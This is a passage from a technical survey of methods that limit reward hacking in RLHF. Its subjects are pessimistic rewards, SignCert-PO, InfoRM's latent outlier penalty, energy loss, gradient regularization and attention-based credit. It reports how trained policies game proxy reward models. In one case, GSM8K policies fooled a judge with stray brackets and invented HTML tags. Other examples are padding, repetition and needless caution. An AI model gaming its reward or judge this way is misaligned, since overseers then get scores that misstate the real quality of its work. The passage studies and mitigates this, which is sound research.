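Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed and the one trained on PET's did not, which is good evidence that PET removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. But PET's 40.8% is barely above the 40.2% that an ordinary reward model achieved with a KL penalty, so for summaries PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. PET did better when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO, the best baseline. The model that judged these film review results had also supplied the preference labels.

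The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* adds to its title the claim that KL regularization is not necessary. The theory supports only a weaker claim, that best-of-$n$ sampling with PET's reward does about as well as best-of-$n$ sampling with any other reward function, provided the data cover the responses chosen with that other function. This resembles the coverage guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for χPO. PET's guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded, that the model can represent the true reward, and that training finds the exact solution. It does not cover a policy trained with PPO.

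Best-of-64 sampling stays within about 3.2 nats of the starting model, whereas the PPO policy ended 114 nats away. PET had therefore corrected errors only among responses that the starting model writes fairly often, yet the policy succeeded far outside that range. Perhaps lowering the scores of overrated responses near the starting model also corrected the reward further away, but two small tasks are not enough to show that it would do so in general.

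Pessimism may also overlap with a KL penalty. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) trains a policy to reproduce the score differences of a reward model. It shows that optimising for the worst case over a family of plausible reward models is equivalent to adding a KL term to this training objective.

The NeurIPS version also reports that PET's reward model has little bias towards long responses, unlike an ordinary reward model. PET could plausibly reduce this bias when best-of-64 selection keeps choosing long responses, because step 3 then lowers their scores. But if annotators consistently preferred longer responses, the loss on their labels would work against this correction.

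### Reweighting responses with fragile advantages

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and adjust how much each response counts in training. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), builds on Dr.GRPO and its group-relative advantages. It measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, which would reverse the direction of the update.

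Let $h_j$ be the last-layer embedding of response $j$, $\bar h$ the average embedding of its group, and $w$ the weights of the output layer. The advantage is then $A_j = w^{\top}(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes it by $\delta^{\top}(h_j-\bar h)$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along $h_j - \bar h$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

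SignCert-PO assumes the weights may be wrong by up to a chosen amount $\epsilon$ and replaces each advantage with its worst value under that assumption, $(1-\epsilon/\Delta_j)\,A_j$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 1 from the group's average embedding and the other is at a distance of 5, so their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first response's advantage falls to 0.3 and the second's falls to −0.5, so training discourages the second response.

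For each batch, the algorithm computes $\Delta_j$ for every response, sets $\epsilon$ to a chosen quantile of these values, rescales the advantages and updates the policy as usual. A quantile of 0.4, which Ono and colleagues used in one set of experiments, reverses the update for 40% of the responses in every batch, however accurate the reward model is. Low-scoring responses can also be reversed, because SignCert-PO is pessimistic about the direction of the update, not the quality of the response. If the second response had an advantage of −0.5, for example, training would encourage it.

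The table adds three methods to the win rates from the same experiments in the BSPO section. Asterisks again mark single runs.

| Task and policy | Dr.GRPO | Variance-weighted ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1* | 69.1* | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8* | 90.0* | 91.2 |
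| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3* | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9* | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, and BSPO had the highest in the other. The gains were large for the weakest policy and the smaller AlpacaFarm policy, but small for the 3-billion-parameter policies. SignCert-PO also added no time per step, whereas AdvPO increased it from 7.5 to 10.9 seconds with Pythia 1B. The ensemble's poor results are harder to interpret because Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, though using larger ones did not help with Pythia 1B.

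For Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO would also have beaten Dr.GRPO with early stopping. Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, and that peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward. But both methods collapsed when the KL weight was 0.001 instead of 0.01, so SignCert-PO still depends on a KL penalty, whereas PET did not need one in its own experiments.

### Uncertainty far from the data

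Pessimism works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong. According to earlier work that Eisenstein and colleagues cite, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for inputs unlike the training examples. Suppose each of the padded answer's four scores is proportional to a feature such as length. For an answer $x$ times as long, the average score is $x$ and the variance is $0.005x^2$. The variance-weighted reward is then $x - 0.0025x^2$, which keeps rising until the answer is 200 times as long.

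AdvPO's formula accounts for distance from the data, but it measures that distance between embeddings. If the network gives a new kind of bad response almost the same embedding as a familiar good one, the estimated uncertainty is low. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such methods capture the uncertainty from few preference pairs but not the uncertainty in the representation.

SignCert-PO's measure, $\Delta_j$, has a different limit. The advantage is proportional to the distance $\|h_j-\bar h\|$, so the distance cancels and $\Delta_j$ depends only on the direction in which a response differs from its group. A response that differs in exactly the direction the reward model favours therefore counts as highly robust, however far out it is.

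Ono and colleagues tested whether $\Delta_j$ remains informative. For responses from the reference model, advantages with a larger $\Delta_j$ agreed more often with the gold model's. During training, $\Delta_j$ continued to predict whether an advantage's sign would stay the same under random changes to the whole reward model, but this tests the reward model's stability, not its accuracy. The reweighting did help, as fewer advantages had the wrong sign than under Dr.GRPO. However, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses was still only about 60%, while under Dr.GRPO it fell towards 50%.

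If the uncertainty estimate is unreliable, a stronger penalty may mostly suppress good responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization For Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* addresses this by minimising the worst-case regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one under the same reward function. A reward function that gives every policy a low score therefore no longer dominates the training objective.

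Another option is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations and retrains its output layers after every policy update. On a dialogue benchmark, this raised win rates by 5 to 8 percentage points over the same training with a fixed reward model. However, the method uses no new human labels. It treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a preference pair, so when the reward model overrates a response, the update can reinforce the error. Iterated RLHF avoids this by collecting new human preferences on the policy's responses, but it costs more.

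## Latent-space and gradient penalties

AdvPO and SignCert-PO use the reward model's embeddings as they are, so both can fail when a bad response has almost the same embedding as a good one. InfoRM changes how the reward model forms these embeddings, aiming to make bad responses easier to distinguish from good ones. EPPO looks for warning signs in the activations of the policy's last layer, and gradient regularization looks for them in the gradient that updates the policy.

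### The information bottleneck

A reward model can learn to give higher scores for any feature that happened to accompany the preferred responses in its training data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to prevent this with InfoRM, which they first proposed in 2024. InfoRM makes the reward model compress each response into a short, noisy vector before scoring it.

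An added layer, the encoder, outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\tau_k$ for each of 128 or 256 dimensions. The software draws a random vector $s$ from these normal distributions, and a small network, the decoder, computes the reward from $s$ alone. The space of these vectors is the latent space. Training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ its latent vector and $Y$ the annotator's choice. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours vectors that predict the choice, and the second penalises anything else the vectors contain about the text. Nobody can compute either term directly for a language model, so the actual loss uses bounds on them:

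$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second adds $\tfrac12(\mu_k^2+\tau_k^2-1-\log\tau_k^2)$ for each dimension, which is zero only if the dimension is standard normal noise and carries no information. A dimension with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 nats per response. With $\beta = 0.1$, that adds 0.16 to the loss for a pair of responses, so keeping the dimension reduces the total loss only if it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by more than 0.16. For comparison, guessing at random gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69.

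The practical loss therefore penalizes all information about a response, including the useful part. It removes features that predict the labels weakly and keeps those that predict them well, whether or not those features should have influenced the annotators.

InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on test data from the same source as its training data. On four benchmarks from other sources, it was more accurate with all four language models that Miao and colleagues tried. Most of these gains were small, ranging from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

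### Hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues trained policies with PPO and passed the policies' responses through InfoRM's encoder. They asked GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay far from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's responses in the latent space, while the other responses lay among the SFT responses.

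They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\bar s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the SFT responses' latent vectors. This distance counts a shift as large if SFT responses rarely vary in that direction. If they vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one dimension and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats the two shifts alike, and it separated hacked from normal responses poorly.

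The bottleneck may explain the pattern. The decoder scores a response from its latent vector alone, so a response can score far above the SFT responses only if its vector differs from theirs. Compression removes much of the unrelated variation that could hide such a difference. In a standard reward model's embeddings, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacks. However, a response that is much better than the SFT model's must also have a different vector, so distance alone cannot distinguish improvement from reward hacking.

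### The latent penalty

The 2025 paper adds a penalty called IBL (information bottleneck latent) on this distance. Before reinforcement learning starts, the software encodes a set of SFT responses and stores the mean and covariance of their latent vectors. During PPO, it takes each new response's latent vector from the reward model, computes the distance and replaces the reward with $r(x,y) - \gamma D(s)$. Unlike the KL penalty, IBL should hardly penalize writing "don't" instead of "do not", because the choice barely affects the latent vector.

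Miao and colleagues justify the penalty as a form of pessimism. Their derivation resembles AdvPO's, but they lower each response's score separately, whereas AdvPO evaluates the policy's average embedding. They assume that the reward is a linear function of the latent vector and that the SFT model wrote the preference pairs. In the main experiments, however, the pairs came from two Anthropic datasets, while the SFT model was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

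With a linear reward, the penalty can also be too weak at every distance. In the direction that raises the score fastest, each unit of distance adds one standard deviation of the SFT responses' scores. If that standard deviation is 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, each unit adds 1 to the score and 0.1 to the penalty, so moving further out always increases the penalized reward. Miao and colleagues found $\gamma = 0.1$ sufficient in practice, perhaps because their decoder is not linear.

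The same distances can serve as a warning during training. If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances follow a known chi-squared distribution. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses with distances so large that less than 1% of SFT responses would be expected to reach them. With the standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Stopping training at that point gave better policies than a KL penalty on the two datasets tested.

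This signal is useful because it needs no human labels, but developers should not take the 1% literally, because the researchers discarded extreme SFT vectors to make the rest look more normally distributed. They also applied a transformation that makes hacked responses easier to separate.

The table compares policies trained with InfoRM and IBL against policies trained with InfoRM and either no penalty or a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the IBL policy won and lost, according to GPT-4. The rest were ties.

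| Policy | Helpful prompts, no penalty | Helpful prompts, KL | Harmful prompts, no penalty | Harmful prompts, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28–24 | 57–13 | 39–16 | 30–24 |
| Mistral-7B | 32–19 | 51–16 | 42–20 | 33–27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32–28 | 51–17 | 35–20 | 32–28 |
| Llama3-8B | 26–21 | 62–17 | 44–18 | 32–26 |

Hacking was more common on the prompts in the last two columns, which test whether a model avoids harmful answers. Both penalties helped on these prompts, and IBL was only slightly better than KL. On ordinary requests for help, InfoRM showed no visible hacking even without a penalty. The KL penalty apparently limited how much those policies improved, while IBL did not. IBL's main advantage over KL therefore seems to be that it does less harm when no penalty is needed.

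InfoRM still needs a penalty. On the harmfulness prompts, InfoRM without a penalty did worse than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, slightly for Llama3-8B (25% wins, 27% losses) and clearly for Qwen2.5-7B (30% wins, 38% losses).

### Energy loss in the policy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look for hacking in the policy's last layer. They add up the absolute values of the activations entering the layer, subtract the same sum for those leaving it, and average over the response's tokens. This "energy loss" rose during PPO in all the models they tested, and most in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Their algorithm, EPPO, subtracts from the reward a multiple of the difference between the policy's energy loss and the SFT model's on the same prompt. With Llama3-8B on helpful prompts, EPPO won 59% of comparisons with KL-penalised PPO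 and lost 11%. Combined with InfoRM, it won 46% and lost 17% against InfoRM alone. With Mistral-7B on harmfulness prompts, it only matched the KL penalty. The theoretical support is weaker than these results. They prove that, up to a threshold, more energy loss lowers an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt and response. A lower value of this bound does not mean that responses are less relevant, and past the threshold the bound rises again.

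### From small gradients to accurate rewards

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that many hacks are fragile. For example, a judge model might give full marks to a wrong answer because of an odd arrangement of brackets. A small change to the policy breaks the arrangement and loses the marks, so the high score is a narrow peak. A good answer keeps most of its score when the wording changes slightly.

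Let $J(\phi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$. Gradient regularization maximises

$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

and the argument for it has three steps.

The first is that small gradients favour flat maxima. A small parameter change alters $J$ by at most about the size of the gradient times the size of the change, so $J$ is nearly constant wherever gradients are small. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, narrow or broad, so the penalty can act only as the policy approaches the top or when training noise pushes it off.

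A small change to the parameters changes what the policy writes. If $J$ barely falls under any such change, the proxy reward cannot be steep around the policy's typical responses, so two similar responses from this policy will rarely have proxy scores more than some amount $K$ apart.

The last step connects steepness to error. Assume that two responses within a distance $\delta$ of each other differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy scores differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is greater than $L\delta$, the proxy exaggerates the difference. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

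$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013.

This inequality shows that a steep proxy is inaccurate, but a flat proxy can be inaccurate too. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same score is flat, but its scores can't be used to rank responses.

Several of the proof's assumptions also fail for text. The proof treats a response as a point in continuous space and the policy as a normal distribution around an average response, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. There is no obvious distance between two texts, so Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it with the language model's hidden states. Even then, the true reward may not be smooth. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 13" are close by most measures, but only one can be right, a problem the researchers acknowledge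 for reasoning tasks. The evidence for using the method with language models therefore comes from experiments.

### The finite-difference update

Computing the gradient of $\|\nabla J\|^2$ exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one extra gradient. They write the loss as $\mathcal{L} = -J$ and update the policy as follows:

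1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The software computes the gradient of the loss, $g_1 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi)$, and clips it if it is too long.
3. It temporarily moves the parameters a small way along this gradient, to $\phi + \varepsilon g_1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.001$.
4. It computes a second gradient, $g_2$, there, using the same responses and scores.
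5. It restores the original parameters and updates them with the combined gradient $g_1 + \gamma\,(g_2-g_1)/\varepsilon$.

The correction is large where the loss curves sharply and close to zero where the loss is nearly linear, because $g_2$ is then close to $g_1$. In theory, step 4 requires new responses from the shifted policy, but reusing the old ones worked at least as well in a small test and takes much less computation. In one set of mathematics runs, the extra gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

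### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues also found a way to reduce the gradient norm without penalising it. They train with a KL penalty and replace the reference model with the current policy every 200 steps. ProRL, a 2025 project on long training runs for reasoning models, had introduced such resets to stop the KL term from overwhelming the reward.

After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell. The largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the parameters also fell, as did the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses, with labels from a gold model. Each new period therefore began with a more accurate proxy. The researchers recommend training well past the point where the reward stops rising, because most of the fall in the gradient norm comes afterwards.

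On Reddit summaries, resets raised the gold model's preference for the policy over human-written references. The researchers used Dr.GRPO and tuned the KL weight in each case.

| Policy | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

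Resets let the policy move further from its starting point, so a weaker KL penalty might seem to do the same job. The closed form of the KL optimum even suggests that it should. Each period multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ periods

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a single run with weight $\beta/k$. Five periods with $\beta = 0.3$ should thus end at the same policy as one run with $\beta = 0.06$. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on Pythia 1B, the proxy rewards were indeed similar at the expected point, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed weight matched resets at any distance from the starting model. Lowering $\beta$ in stages while keeping the original reference worked better than a fixed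 weight but still fell short.

The formula describes where each period would end if training reached the optimum, but does not describe how training gets there. Two policies can earn the same proxy reward with different responses, some good and some exploitative. Like BSPO, resets appear to move policies off the single curve that Gao and colleagues found for different KL weights.

Ackermann and colleagues mainly credit the falling gradient norm, but when discussing the staged penalty, they also suggest that the new reference helps by keeping the policy near the good region it has just found. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a reset is risky if the policy is already exploiting the proxy, because the penalty then holds it near the exploit. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar failure to recover in iterated RLHF.

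### Gradient regularization against KL

Reference resets need many steps, so Ackermann and colleagues also tested the explicit gradient penalty without a KL term. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 policies. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4.1 Nano judging which response wins. The other figures are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge.

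| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| KL with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | not run | not run |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

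Hacking was clearest in the GSM8K runs. The judge saw the correct answer to every problem, yet in the 0.5-billion-parameter runs, policies trained without a penalty learned to fool it with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, as the theory predicts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, accuracy ended far below its starting level without a penalty but rose by 30 percentage points with the gradient penalty. The KL penalty might have done better with tuning, since the researchers took its weight from their earlier experiments.

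The AlpacaFarm results are less decisive. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the researchers tried only two KL weights. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, they repeated the whole pipeline three times, and the gradient penalty beat KL each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. It helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did slightly better. All the AlpacaFarm runs stopped at their best measured win rate, so stopping too late does not fully explain the gap between the penalised and unpenalised runs.

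The gradient penalty may work less well on summarization. In single-run tests of implementation choices with Pythia 1B, it reached at most 58.4%, below the tuned KL penalty at 62.2% and resets at 78.1%. The runs may have differed in other settings, and Ackermann and colleagues do not compare the methods directly on this task.

With a strong gradient penalty, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses fell below its level at the start of training, which also supports the claim that flatness and accuracy are connected. The policy had apparently moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately than those it was trained on. Neither the KL penalty nor resets produced this effect.

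### Hacks that look ordinary

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the proxy reward can be wrong even at a flat maximum. In that case, the gradient penalty could steer the policy towards reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be a false sign that the policy is not reward hacking. They did not observe this and know of no reward with such a maximum.

Length bias is plausibly a hack that the gradient does not reveal. If annotators preferred longer answers throughout the preference data, the score probably rises gradually with length, without a narrow peak, so adding or removing a sentence changes it only a little. The gradient can also vanish once the policy always uses a hack. If every response to a prompt uses the same hack and earns the same score, all the advantages in Dr.GRPO are zero.

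Penalizing latent outliers has a similar limitation, because the SFT model's responses define what counts as normal. Suppose 8% of those responses are lists of the kind that became far more common in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. These lists widen the covariance, so their average vector can be at most $\sqrt{0.92/0.08} \approx 3.4$ units from the overall mean. In a latent space with 128 dimensions, a typical SFT response is already about 11.3 units away. If the lists are otherwise ordinary, a policy that wrote nothing else would raise the typical distance to at most about 11.8. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this adds a penalty of at most about 0.05. IBL scores each response separately, so it cannot detect that an acceptable kind of response has become too frequent, although Miao and colleagues describe it as acting on the distribution of responses.

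They do report that InfoRM led to shorter responses than a standard reward model, and that IBL shortened them further. As with BSPO, this suggests that the method limits extreme padding, not that it removes the length bias. Their evidence on outliers also doesn't cover flattery or confident falsehoods, since GPT-4 looked only for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. The AlpacaFarm tests of gradient regularization were even less likely to expose a length bias, because the listed settings capped responses at 106 tokens and GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts.

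## Redistributing one score over the tokens

Constraint methods limit how far a policy can exploit a flawed score. Redistribution addresses the sparse signal by spreading the same score over the response's tokens instead of assigning it all at the end. Its connection to reward hacking is indirect. A policy that learns faster from a flawed score may find the flaws sooner, but steadier training may also let it reach the same reward while staying closer to the reference model.

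### Attention Based Credit

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Attention Based Credit (ABC), which uses the reward model's attention weights to divide the score among the tokens. Reward models are usually transformers, which represent each token partly as a weighted average of information from the text so far. The weights in this average are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The reward model computes the score from the last token's representation, so the weights at that position give some indication of which tokens influenced the score.

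ABC takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the tokens that the policy wrote. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting share of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, that token receives

$$\hat r_t = m\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y) + (1-m)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\;r(x,y)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 for the last token and 0 for the others. The mixing weight $m$ lies between 0, which gives ordinary RLHF, and 1, which spreads the whole score.

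Suppose a policy answers the riddle from the gold and proxy experiment with "It is a tornado." in five tokens, and the small proxy scores this answer 0.90.

| | It | is | a | tornado | . | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Reward, $m=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reward, $m=0.5$ | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.225 | 0.585 | 0.90 |
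| Reward, $m=1$ | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The reward model computes its attention weights anyway, so ABC needs very little extra computation, but the policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens. Because every share is positive, every token's reward has the same sign as the score. ABC therefore rewards or punishes the good and bad parts of a response together if both receive attention, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

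### Testing the proof that the optimum is unchanged

Chan and colleagues claim that any policy that is optimal under ABC's rewards is also optimal under the original reward. Their proof relies on potential-based shaping, a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. It concerns extra rewards of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ assigns a fixed number to each state. Adding such rewards does not change which policy is best. Without discounting, the extra rewards over one response add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. The start is the prompt, which is the same for every response. If finished responses all have the same potential, normally zero, shaping therefore shifts every return for that prompt by the same amount.

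For a partial response $s$ of $t$ tokens, Chan and colleagues use the potential

$$\Phi(s) = r(x,y)\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$$

The difference between two successive potentials is then $\alpha_t\,r(x,y)$, as the proof requires. But the score and the attention shares come from the finished response $y$, and $s$ does not determine how the response will end. In the example, the potential after "It" is 0.09 if the policy then writes "tornado". If it writes "sponge" instead, with a score of 0.23 and the same attention shares, the potential after "It" is 0.023. A function of the state cannot have two values in one state, so the theorem does not apply.

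Chan and colleagues define $y$ as the response the policy would write from $s$ onward. If the policy always picks its most likely token, there is only one such response, and the potential has a single value. The proof still fails when the policy tries a different token, because the predicted responses before and after that token then differ, and the change in potential is no longer the token's share. The potential would also change whenever training updated the policy.

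The conclusion holds for a simpler reason. The shares sum to 1, so without discounting

$$\sum_t \hat r_t = m\,r(x,y) + (1-m)\,r(x,y) = r(x,y)$$

Redistributing the score does not change any response's return, so it does not change any policy's average return or which policy is best. This argument also covers $m=1$, which the published proof leaves out. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, since the penalty is a separate term.

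The argument fails if rewards are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward for the first token of a 200-token response keeps its full value, while the same reward for the last token is multiplied by 0.135. The policy could then increase its discounted return by putting whatever the reward model attends to at the beginning.

### The same objective with different updates

Equal returns guarantee the same optimal policy, but they don't guarantee that PPO will find it. PPO computes a token's advantage using only the rewards from that token onward. This is normally harmless because the earlier rewards are already fixed, but under ABC they still depend on how the response ends.

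Suppose a policy has written half a response and can finish it in two ways. With ending A, the whole response scores 1.0 and the first half attracts 80% of the attention. With ending B, it scores 0.5 and the first half attracts 20%. If $m=1$, the rewards still to come are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the advantages favour B even though A scores twice as high. Keeping part of the score at the end can prevent this error. With $m=0.5$, the rewards still to come are 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B, so the advantages favour A.

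The protection is incomplete because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing in ordinary RLHF, but under ABC with $m=0.5$ it makes the remaining rewards 3.6 for A and 4.95 for B, which favours B again. Developers who use ABC therefore have a reason to centre the scores around zero, so that an arbitrary constant does not raise the reward for endings that attract attention.

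### Faster learning of the same hack

ABC leaves returns unchanged, so the tornado still scores 0.90 and the sponge, the correct answer, still scores 0.23. The optimal policy under a KL penalty depends only on returns and the reference model, so no choice of attention weights changes the factor by which it favours the tornado.

ABC does change how clearly the reward signal identifies the choice that matters. At $m=1$, "tornado" receives 0.45 as soon as the policy writes it, and "sponge" would receive 0.115. Under ordinary RLHF both words receive zero, and the rewards differ only at the full stop. The more accurately attention picks out a feature that the proxy overrates, the faster a policy can learn to produce it.

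Chan and colleagues warn that their method, ABC, could worsen over-fitting to the reward model because it improves optimisation. They report no more over-optimisation than with ordinary RLHF, but say they have not explored this fully. They also suggest combining ABC with an ensemble of reward models, whose uncertainty could inform the token rewards.

A number of training steps chosen for ordinary PPO may therefore be too many for ABC. If the policy covers the same distance in half the steps, a run of the usual length could pass the peak in gold reward. A stopping rule based on KL divergence would adjust for the difference in speed, but only if gold reward still peaks at about the same distance.

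### What ABC improved

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary RLHF and with a uniform baseline that gives every token an equal share of the score. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to answer requests for help. The table shows the average proxy reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

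| Task | ABC | Ordinary RLHF | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

These averages cover all of training, so faster learning raises them even when the final policies are equally good. On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary RLHF's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps, and it also ended higher. On summaries, the intervals overlap. In dialogue, the uniform baseline accounts for about 86% of ABC's gain, so most of the benefit there came from spreading the score over the tokens rather than from weighting it by attention. The weights clearly mattered on film reviews, where replacing the reward model's attention with the policy's own removed most of the advantage.

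The difference grew with response length. Chan and colleagues restricted the film reviews to set length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160 tokens. As length increased, more runs of ordinary RLHF collapsed after finding a good policy, though the runs that didn't collapse did about as well as with short reviews. ABC and the uniform baseline remained stable at every length. Better PPO settings might have prevented some of the collapses, but the researchers did not search for them extensively.

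The factor $\lambda$ in PPO's advantage formula helps explain this result because it shrinks the influence of distant rewards. With $\lambda=0.95$, the final score has a direct weight of 0.29 in the first token's advantage for a 25-token response, but only 0.0005 for a 150-token response. The advantages of early tokens in a long response therefore depend almost entirely on the critic, which must learn from the same distant reward. Spreading the score gives the critic nearby rewards to predict, and Chan and colleagues found that its error fell faster with ABC.

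ABC also earned more proxy reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every KL divergence from the reference model. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, found a similar pattern with a different redistribution method and concluded that its improvements were genuine. But the plots do not measure true quality, and more proxy reward at the same KL divergence could also mean more exploitation. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives some support to the view that the improvements are genuine, because a larger proxy gain at the same chi-squared divergence raises the guaranteed true reward. However, these experiments measured KL divergence, which can be small even when the chi-squared divergence is large.

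The best evidence that ABC improved quality comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares two models' answers to a fixed set of questions. The ABC policy beat the ordinary RLHF policy 69.32% of the time (with an uncertainty of 1.62 points). If gold reward was still rising for both policies, the one that learned faster would be ahead. A single comparison cannot show whether ABC's gold reward would peak earlier or fall further than ordinary RLHF's with more training.

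### RED and the scores of unfinished responses

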